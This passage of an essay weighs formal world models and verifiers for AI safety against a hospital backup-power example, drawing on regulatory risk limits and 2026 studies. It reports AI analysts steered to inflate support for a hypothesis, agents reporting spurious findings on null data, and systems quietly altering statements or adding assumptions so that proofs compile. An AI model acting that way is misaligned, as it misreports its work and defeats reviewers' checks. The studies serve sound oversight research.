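The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on large aeroplanes starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so the agency reasons that system failures in new designs should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. It then assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic and divides this allowance equally among them, which limits each to 1 in a billion per flight hour. The agency admits that the figure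 of 100 is arbitrary. If it had assumed 1,000, the limit would be ten times as strict. The US Federal Aviation Administration also uses 1 in a billion.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already run. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's chance of dying in an accident, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their chance of dying of cancer. These goals are hard to check directly, because engineers would have to model how the weather would spread a radioactive cloud and how people would evacuate. The NRC therefore also uses a benchmark that engineers can calculate from the plant alone, which is that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, or less than once a century on average across 100 reactors.

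These figures use different units (per flight hour, per year of a reactor's operation), and the hospital's limit applies to a single power cut, so anyone who borrows one has to convert it first.

A single figure also doesn't show how many people an accident would hurt at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which reviews the history of nuclear risk limits, credits the engineer Chauncey Starr with distinguishing individual risk from societal risk, and notes that the two often conflict. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person is harmed, and societal risk concerns the total harm to everyone. The nuclear and aviation industries commonly show societal risk as an F–N curve, which plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people for each value of *N*.

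Such a curve would have helped the hospital's dialysis patients, whose risk of losing power was 3 in 10,000 while the risk of a total blackout was only 1 in a million. If losing power to the dialysis unit would kill five people and a total blackout would kill 50, the two events are separate points on the curve and need separate limits. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated the country's nuclear sites, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A hospital that loses mains power twice a year and only just meets its limit of 1 in 10,000 per power cut would be exactly at that threshold.

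Nothing comparable exists for advanced AI. *Safety Co-Option* argues that, because society has never agreed how much risk from AI it will tolerate, AI companies can use the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against limits that nobody can verify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the best practice among leading developers is to rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do. A verifier cannot compare a probability with such a description. The same paper also finds that developers have no mature way to combine many separate risks into one judgment. The aviation regulators' division by 100 is crude, but it makes the allowances for separate failures add up to the total.

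### Letting the people affected set the limit

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave risk limits to collective deliberation. The argument for this is that benefit and harm fall on different people, and the modeller has no special authority to trade one against the other. But people disagree about how much risk to accept, and a verifier needs a specific number to check against.

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months to develop ways to help the public deliberate about acceptable risk, bargaining methods that can handle irreconcilable differences in risk tolerance, and tools to draw F–N curves from what people say they would accept. It funded six teams. One, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on deliberation. Another, led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, works on aggregating preferences about safety. Brill's project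 supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026), which applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to collective consent. In her 2026 plan, Ammann aims for specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, which is a higher standard than matching people's first answers.

Voting methods can combine different people's answers into one number. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends procedures based on the median, because extreme or strategic answers have little effect on it. Suppose five people propose limits on the hospital's chance of a blackout, in units of 1 in 10,000. The finance manager proposes 10, the engineer 1, a nurse 0.5, a patients' representative 0.1 and a bereaved relative 0.001. The average is 2.3, and the finance manager can raise it to 20 by proposing 100 instead. The median stays at 0.5 however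 high the finance manager's proposal is.

No panel member can move the median much by exaggerating, but whoever chooses the members can change it substantially. If the hospital adds two more engineers who also propose 1, the median rises to 1, and the schedule based on the maker's record passes again. The panel also needs to know what the limit applies to. If it votes only on total blackouts, it will not protect the dialysis unit, however strict the limit. *AI of the People* treats the choice of what to measure as a separate vote, and describes choosing the measure and the number together as an open problem. The paper also calls for separate authorisation for each use of an AI system, since people's preferences may differ greatly between uses.

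A mixture of options might satisfy everyone when no single option does. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how to find a mixture of systems that all stakeholders accept, or prove that none exists, using as few accept-or-reject questions as possible. Suppose a cheap schedule costs £20,000 with a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout, and a careful one costs £60,000 with a 0.1 in 10,000 chance. The patients' representative rejects any risk above 1 in 10,000 and the finance manager rejects any cost above £30,000, so neither schedule is acceptable to both. Running the cheap one in 80% of weeks, chosen at random, gives an average risk of 0.9 in 10,000 at an average cost of £28,000, and both accept. But patients admitted in a cheap week still face a risk of 1.1 in 10,000, which is again Starr's conflict between individual and societal risk. A verifier that checks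 each week separately would reject the cheap weeks.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that decisions about the risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament and can draw on researchers' advice. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and companies are not obliged to act when their own safety assessments differ from the institute's.

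The committee's position is compatible with ARIA's research, since a minister could adopt a panel's median and answer for it in Parliament. The position also settles who is to blame if the number is wrong, which a panel of volunteers cannot do. But a national government's reach is limited, and the committee notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction.

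Panels and ministers are unlikely to be asked about the model error, ε. Suppose the hospital's panel agrees on a limit of 1 in 10,000 a day and the engineer then accepts a model error of 1 in 10,000 an hour. The verifier enforces the limit in the specification exactly, yet patients may face up to 25 times the risk the panel accepted, because the model error can add 24 in 10,000 a day. To prevent this, the panel would have to set its limit on the real risk and make the engineer show how much of that limit the model error uses up.

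## What happens when AI systems make the modelling choices

A hospital board that distrusts a prior or an error tolerance can ask the engineer who chose it to explain the choice. But people can't write a world model by hand for every new situation, so AI systems will probably write a growing share of them. This makes it possible to test the critics' claim that an AI system's judgment still shapes the models it writes. If it does, those models should vary with things that ought not to matter, such as a belief mentioned in the instructions, or even between two runs with the same instructions.

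Researchers have tested the modelling choices AI systems make in world models and, with many more runs, in statistical analyses. A statistical analysis is simpler than a world model but requires similar choices, such as which cases to count, which variables to include and how to express uncertainty.

### Models that run and models that fit

A valid model runs without error, while a faithful one also represents the situation it is meant to. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues compared validity and faithfulness in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Of the 135 AI-written game models in the study, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference.

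They wrote 44 scenarios: ten toy environments for testing their own scoring, nine simple games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations involving things like scarce resources or disputed authority, and 14 that turned on local custom. Five language models then translated all but the toy scenarios into stochastic games, which list the players, the possible states, each player's actions and observations, and the probability of every outcome. The researchers put 410 first attempts through three kinds of check:

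1. A mechanical audit ran each world model and confirmed, for example, that its probabilities summed to 1.
2. A structural comparison matched its states, actions and outcomes against a reference and scored the overlap from 0 to 1.
3. A semantic checklist looked for elements the model should include and assumptions it should avoid.

In the hospital example, the audit would confirm that the probabilities of starting and failing sum to one, but it would not show that the fuel tank was missing from the model. The checklist would show this only if someone had included fuel on it.

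| Language model | Games: passed the audit (of 27) | Games: matched the reference exactly (of 27) | Open situations: passed the audit (of 27) | Open situations: share of expected features included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 8 | 27 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 9 | 17 | 30% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 6 | 17 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 4 | 16 | 38% |

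The average structural score in the games was 0.37, and the usual fault was extra structure. One game's description ruled out inventing new bid amounts, and the reference had two bid levels. But Claude Opus 5 wrote a world model with four levels and 101 states, which changes the strategies available to the players.

In the open situations, by contrast, four of the five language models left out most of the expected features. The five also disagreed about whether to include chance. Ten of the 11 world models examined from Claude Opus 5 contained random events, against one of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A world model without chance would be useless for the hospital, because if the generators always start, every schedule passes with a blackout risk of zero, however many failed starts the test log records.

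Repeating the same request also produced different world models. The researchers sent each game to each language model three times, with identical wording and the setting meant to make answers most repeatable. Only four of the 45 pairings of language model and game matched the reference all three times.

A model could miss the reference without being wrong, because the scoring also penalises models that are merely more detailed. One hand-written toy model scored only 0.68 for this reason. Scores also differed more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games allow several reasonable descriptions. The comparison stopped three moves into each game, and the researchers did not measure whether the differences would change a plan or a safety result.

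But this defence of the AI systems also supports the critics, because if most of the unmatched models are reasonable, the AI system chose among several defensible descriptions, and the audit passed nearly all of them without showing that it had made a choice. The audit also passed the invented bids, which were a plain error.

### The dinner in Riyadh

For the 14 scenarios about custom, Djaffal and colleagues compared a version that named the country with one that did not. On the semantic checklist this made almost no difference, and no language model's average score moved by more than 0.019. The structural scores moved more. Naming the country lowered them by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.021 for Claude Opus 5, and raised Llama's by 0.010. (DeepSeek's scores without a country are estimates based on the other four.)

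In one scenario, a robot is setting out seats for a corporate dinner at a private venue in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to sit together, but a member of the venue's staff privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. The researchers thought a faithful model should leave this conflict unresolved, because the robot has no authority to settle it and the dinner's location does not settle it either.

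With Saudi Arabia named, Qwen's world model had five possible endings and GPT-5.6 Sol's had two. With no country named, GPT-5.6 Sol's endings changed to a review by human staff and a structured inquiry, and the robot had fewer actions available. Llama's world model allowed an ending in which somebody dismisses the complaint only when no country was named. Qwen's world model kept the disagreement open under the labels for Saudi Arabia, India and China, but had a single ending under a label for a Native American setting in the United States.

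In a second, higher-stakes scenario, a robot in a personnel office receives an anonymous complaint, without evidence, against a manager. In the model Llama wrote under an Indian label, the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps, while under the Native American label it went through a chain of 16 states. None of the language models wrote a stereotype into its model, so a search for offensive words would have found nothing.

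A country's name can carry real information, since mains power fails more often in some countries than in others and a generator model ought to reflect that. A more serious problem is that this part of the study collected only one model for each combination of scenario, language model and label. Identical requests produced different models in the games, so some of the differences between labels may be ordinary variation between runs. One researcher also judged by hand how serious each difference was. The researchers have designed a test in which at least two people would compare the models without seeing the labels, but have not yet run it.

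The study shows that a checklist can give two models nearly the same score even when they allow different outcomes. A verifier computes its guarantee from the outcomes a model allows, so the guarantee can change while the checklist score stays the same. The study has not established that the AI systems are biased about Saudi Arabia.

### The same data in different hands

Human experts also disagree about how to model the same data, and any fair test of AI systems has to account for that. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported that, of 29 teams using the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found statistically significant evidence that they do and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

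Nate Breznau and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with 73 teams, asking whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded the teams' choices and tried to use them to explain the spread. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) report in *ForkSCOPE* that the factors the organisers had identified explained 2.6% of the variance and left 95.2% unexplained.

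This is bad news for the idea that writing down the main choices makes a result understandable. But the record may simply have been too coarse. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same immigration data and logged every analysis they tried. After an AI review had removed the badly flawed ones, 4,392 remained. From the choices alone, a program could predict quite well whether an analysis would find a positive or a negative effect. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. (Predicting the sign is easier than predicting the size of the estimate, and the researchers had suggested the main kinds of choice to the agents beforehand.)

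The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that counted the immigrants already living in a country leaned strongly towards a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals leaned towards a positive one. Both measures are sensible, and neither would look suspicious in a report.

Miao and colleagues also found that the middle 95% of the results covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own confidence interval. A reader who saw only one analysis and its margin of error would therefore have seen about a third of the real uncertainty. A hospital that receives one blackout probability from one AI-written model has the same problem, and it may not even receive a margin of error.

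### What it takes to steer an AI analyst

A researcher can change an AI analyst's outlook and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with people. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this with four language models and three datasets: the soccer data, a trial of AI tools for programmers and a long-running American election survey. In each of 4,946 runs, an AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and reported whether the hypothesis held.

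The analysts had five personas. One was neutral, a sceptical one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and an enthusiastic one was already convinced that it was true. The fourth was told to search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth was given the same instructions, but was also told to reach that result by any means and not to mention this in the report.

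The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the fifth persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by the neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic personas, and 53% and 57% of those by the two that sought support for the hypothesis. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Some of the remaining analyses were methodologically acceptable but still favoured the conclusion their instructions encouraged.

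The sceptical and enthusiastic personas differed little from each other. Telling an AI analyst that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect compared with telling it to find support. This is the best evidence that an AI system's opinions do not inevitably affect its models. Bertran and colleagues note that the prior beliefs of the human teams that analysed the soccer data also had no strong link to their results.

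Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reached a similar conclusion with stronger systems. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. Under neutral instructions, the agents' estimates were mostly close to those of human teams. The researchers then told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007. Among human teams, those who opposed immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

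Miao and colleagues found the opposite on the same question. Their agents also received only a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between agents given pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. A smaller gap remained when the team scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

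The difference may come from how long each agent searched and what it had to report. In Miao and colleagues' study, each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The pro- and anti-immigration agents had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and widened again when they picked the final analysis. In one case, two agents saw almost the same slightly negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added a correction. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, so their main measure would not show an agent choosing a preferred estimate at the end.

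Both agents' reactions were defensible, which makes the problem hard to audit. Of the 160 final analyses, 86% passed the AI review, with no significant difference between the camps, and human experts also passed most of a sample.

An explicit instruction has a much larger effect, sometimes on the conclusions rather than the estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. Under neutral instructions, ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a decision rule it had fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, only two did. In one run, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates in the expected direction amounted to support. Codex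 was much less affected, with its share rising from 15% to 25%.

A formal world model offers protection only at the last step, where the AI system cannot drop the verifier's pass rule when the answer is inconvenient. But an AI system trying to get the hospital to accept its schedule could still choose the generator maker's test record as the prior, the only one of the three priors under which the schedule passed.

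Newer systems still have this problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A sound procedure should report a significant effect about 5% of the time. The agents did so between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst who ran independent analyses and reported only the most significant result would need about 15 analyses to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

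These agents were asked only to find something interesting, which is close to what many users ask for, and were not told which result to favour. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not fix the error rate, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. In another test on real data, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search and was still 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result looked significant. Models differed on the data from a well-known minimum wage study, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the numbers looked favourable.

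This gives the hospital another reason not to let the AI system that proposes a schedule also model the generators. Such a system carries its blind spots into both tasks, and it has a reason to favour a particular result, as the confirmation-seeking analysts did. An AI system that models the generators before anyone has proposed a schedule has much less reason to favour one result over another.

### Choices that the checklist leaves out

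If AI systems documented every modelling choice, reviewers could at least dispute those choices. Bertran and colleagues tested how much documentation helps by giving AI analysts the written method of one human team from the soccer study and letting them depart from it where they judged that justified. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the written method left open did not change the conclusion.

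This is encouraging because it suggests that a good description leaves an AI system little room to impose its own judgment, but the evidence comes from one method on one dataset. The soccer study is also famous, and Bertran and colleagues found that some analysts in pilot runs recited its published findings instead of analysing the data. The main experiment used an auditor to catch such runs, but familiarity with the published findings could still influence an analyst in less visible ways.

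Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' decisions into a fixed set of categories, but 33% of the 1,120 decisions in one part of the soccer data fitted none of them. Balaji and colleagues instead used language models to extract the decisions from the code of 204 of those AI analyses and 19 human ones, and based the categories on what the analysts had done.

The method recovered at least 91% of the decision points on the original list. But 60% of the most common decision points in the code were not on that list, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. One example is turning off the software's warnings, which people would be unlikely to include in a list of statistical choices.

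The written reports were also an incomplete guide to the code. Someone who read only the AI analysts' reports would have recovered about 64% of the decisions in their code, compared with 53% for the human reports. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but were never mentioned in the text, though this figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when the researchers used a different language model to do the reading.

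The choice that most affected the verdict was how the analyst estimated the standard errors, which determine how uncertain a result looks. But 36 decision points together predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the size of the estimated effect. Balaji and colleagues studied one dataset and one language model. Repeating their procedure on the same material gave 281 to 317 decision points, with the rare points varying between runs while the most common ones stayed stable.

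At the hospital, an auditor who works from a fixed form, with boxes for the prior, the time step and the shared causes, will probably miss some choices that an AI system made. The auditor has to read the model's code to find them.

### When the proof will not go through

AI systems also have an incentive to change a statement when they fail to prove it, since that may be the quickest way to get a proof. Suppose an AI system cannot prove that the hospital's schedule meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, because the model includes a shared fuel tank. It can add one line assuming that the generators fail independently, and the schedule then passes.

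The best evidence on how often AI systems formalise something other than what was meant comes from mathematics, where they translate ordinary statements into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The computer confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not confirm that the formal statement means what the original author intended. *FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes several ways a translation can fail. The system may turn a true statement into a false one, correct a false statement without saying so, or produce a different claim.

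Quiet correction is the most relevant to safety because it removes the flaw a reviewer needs to see. *LeanSide* (2026) measured it in a system that translates students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (nearly 19%). In 12 cases, the system fixed a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the formal version would not compile otherwise. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

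Other measurements give very different rates, partly because they define the problem differently:

- *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looked for problems with a single right answer where two different answers both passed the checker. It flagged 225 AI-written statements, 6.1% of the total, and both of its judges considered 187 of them unfaithful. A statement can also be wrong in ways that this test cannot detect, so the true rate is probably higher.
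- In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), one of the researchers checked seven successful translations by hand and found four faithful. Of the others, one proved only half of an equivalence, one left a central definition unfinished and one had made the key quantities trivial.
- In *AIProver* (2026), which dealt with research mathematics, 173 attempts compiled and had complete proofs but did not state the intended theorem. Only 61 failed to compile. About four in ten attempts were right as they stood.

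Most of these figures count bad translations of any kind, so they don't show how often an AI system weakened a statement because a proof had failed. Weakening that appears deliberate does occur in long projects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes agents that could make a file compile by adding assumptions to intermediate results. When they did this, the number of unfinished proofs, which the project used to measure progress, fell even though the remaining work had only moved elsewhere. The number rose again when audits restored the intended statements.

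Changing what a proof is about can be legitimate. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents had to write software and prove that it met its specifications. In five cases an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify, and proved all 250 specifications. When the agents had to work with the original algorithms, they proved only 201. An engineer might well do the same and deserve praise for it, provided the specifications covered everything the users cared about. But if users also needed the program to be fast and no specification covered speed, the proofs would still be valid for a program too slow to use.

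## Whether reviewers can find the judgments in a formal model

If a specification omits speed, a proof that a program meets it still passes every check even when the program is too slow to use, so a person has to read the specification and notice the omission. Defenders of formal world models also rely on human review when they argue that a model makes assumptions explicit so that anyone can challenge them. But stating an assumption in the hospital's code protects patients only if a reviewer notices it and questions it.

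Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly on specifications much shorter than a world model.

### Reading a specification

In *STL* ("surprisingly tricky logic"), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of constraints on the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether the constraints guaranteed a blue win. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold and when (for example, that a robot must reach a flag within 20 steps and never meet an opponent). Participants chose among three answers: every plan that obeys the constraints wins, no plan can obey them, or some plan obeys them and still loses.

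Each participant judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every one valid would have scored about 50%.

The participants were much better at recognising good specifications than bad ones. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was whether any losing plan remained. A hospital manager would make the same mistake by judging a proposed maintenance rule safe after picturing one good week, because every week the rule permits has to be safe.

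The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher, but their scores varied widely, and they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. Translating the symbols into English or laying them out as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants preferred the English.

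The test was harsh in some ways. The participants were new to the task and had only some practice questions beforehand, and experts in formal methods are not necessarily used to checking specifications by hand. A hospital could hire a reviewer with years of practice. But the longest specification in the experiment had 49 symbols, and even a page of code about generators has many more. Siu and colleagues also looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable. They found 25, and none involved anyone but its own authors in interpreting the specifications it produced.

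Trained users make mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic, a related language, and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on an applied logic course, and researchers who had used the logic before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

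| Group | Formulas misread | Formulas miswritten |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose the hospital requires that at least two of its three generators stay in service. Without "always", the formula constrains only the first moment, so a verifier will pass a schedule that has two in service on Monday morning and takes all three apart that afternoon. When reading formulas, students had the most trouble with "until". In this logic, "The batteries carry the load until a generator starts" implies that a generator will start. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of reading "until" as if the second event might never happen.

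The researchers did better, as expected, since most of them worked in verification. The questions were also unusually hard, because Greenman and colleagues had picked ones that earlier students had trouble with. But even small error rates add up over a long specification. If a reviewer had a 15% chance of misreading each clause, independently of the others, they would read a ten-clause specification entirely correctly only about one time in five.

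World models may be harder to read strictly than abstract formulas. Siu and colleagues review experiments by Rick Vinter in which computer scientists trained in a specification language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. An engineer who reads a variable named "charged" may think of the word's everyday meaning rather than the rule in the code, which counts any battery above 12.4 volts as charged.

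### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Predictive models raise a similar difficulty. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that worked in exactly the same way and differed only in the number of inputs and whether participants could see inside them.

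People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, which the researchers tentatively attribute to information overload.

The participants were not professional auditors, and they judged predictions, which is easier than judging assumptions in one respect, because a prediction can be obviously absurd. Still, the experiments show that understanding how a model works is different from noticing its mistakes, and people who argue for explicit models tend to treat these as one ability. A board member could learn from the hospital's code exactly how it calculates the blackout probability from failure rates and never ask why the probability is so low.

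### What the work of formalizing exposes

The evidence looks much better for the defenders when people have to write the formal text and make it pass a checker than when they read it afterwards.

Suppose the engineer tries to prove in Lean that the chance of a total blackout is 1 in a million, given only that each of the three generators fails 1 time in 100. The proof fails, because those three numbers do not rule out generators that always fail together. To finish it, the engineer has to add a line stating the assumption that the failures are independent. With a spreadsheet, the engineer would have multiplied the three numbers without thinking about independence.

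Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which are collections of symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. About 100 mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. Most of the errors Axiom found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and omitted conditions that the argument needed. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

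The worst error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. John Walter's 1986 proof depends on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49), according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route to the theorem, and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, helped with the repair. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) concludes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The error could come out without any reader suspecting Walter's claim, because a false claim has no proof and the work stops there until somebody deals with it.

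A smaller case from economics shows more about whether readers notice assumptions. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system found a gap in a famous 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard and built on it in research. The assumption was in print for half a century, but readers trained to look for such gaps paid it no attention until a program could not continue without a proof. When Kominers asked colleagues about it, they were not alarmed and supposed that Aumann knew.

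Software engineers get the same benefit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI model formalize some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think this is a very good way to find bugs because people and AI models have to reason explicitly about assumptions, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct.

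Lean could not accept Walter's claim because it was mathematically false, but it will accept the false assumption that the hospital's three diesel engines, all in one basement, fail independently. Formalizing the argument is still useful because it forces the engineer to write that assumption down. But if the engineer never thought of the fuel tank, formalizing won't reveal the omission, because the proof can be complete without mentioning the tank.

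### Checking a theorem and checking a world model

A hospital board can't trust a certificate in the way mathematicians trust computer-checked proofs, because a person still has to read more to judge the certificate.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the result and said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Because Lean checks the proof, a person has to read only the statement of the theorem, which takes two or three lines.

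Even a two-line formal statement can be wrong. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this error at once.

Statements get longer when they use ideas that are not yet in the standard library, which experts have checked by hand. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code just to state the conjecture. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the AI-written definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Lean code also does not always match the paper it comes with. According to the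 Xena post, OpenAI recently released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

| Result | Lines of proof that a computer checks | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Two or three lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
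| Security of Signal's messaging code | 6.5 million | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor behaviour |
| The hospital's generators | Perhaps a few hundred | The whole model, and the basement |

In mathematics, proving a theorem helps to check that it was stated correctly. If an error in a definition had removed one of the 26 exceptional groups from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. Buzzard therefore thinks the proof in Axiom's code is by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. A proof would not expose a definition loose enough to include every group, because the theorem would then be trivially true. But most mistakes make a deep theorem false, so the proof can't be completed.

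In a world model, mistakes tend to have the opposite effect. An engineer who forgets the fuel tank removes one of the ways the hospital can lose power, which makes the certificate easier to prove. Leaving out technicians, floods or batteries has the same effect. So a successful proof, which reassures Buzzard about the classification, gives the hospital board very little evidence that the model is right, and a suspiciously easy proof might be a reason to check the model again.

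A reader of Fermat's theorem also has everything needed to understand it, because whole numbers have no properties beyond those that follow from their definition. A reviewer of the generator model could understand every line and still not know whether the three fuel lines meet behind a wall, because someone has to go downstairs to check. A short model is therefore not necessarily easy to check, even though a short theorem usually is.

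Proofs about software fall somewhere in between. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging app. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or about 520 pages at 50 lines a page. That is a lot to read, but reviewers can do it, and they can check the part about the processor against the manufacturer's manual.

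Software proofs also have an advantage over ordinary assurances because their limits are part of the theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents its work with Theorem on 123 libraries as a defence now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the results hold only for inputs below 64 megabytes in a modelled processor and operating system. A developer whose program must open a 100-megabyte file can see that the proof does not apply. Ordinary testing gives no such boundary, and a tester who reports that a program "never crashed" may not remember how large the files were.

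The hospital's certificate could state similar limits, for example that it covers power cuts of up to 24 hours, which would help the board a great deal. But authors can state only the limits they have thought of, and an engineer who never considered contaminated diesel will not write that the certificate assumes clean fuel.

### What four months of auditing found

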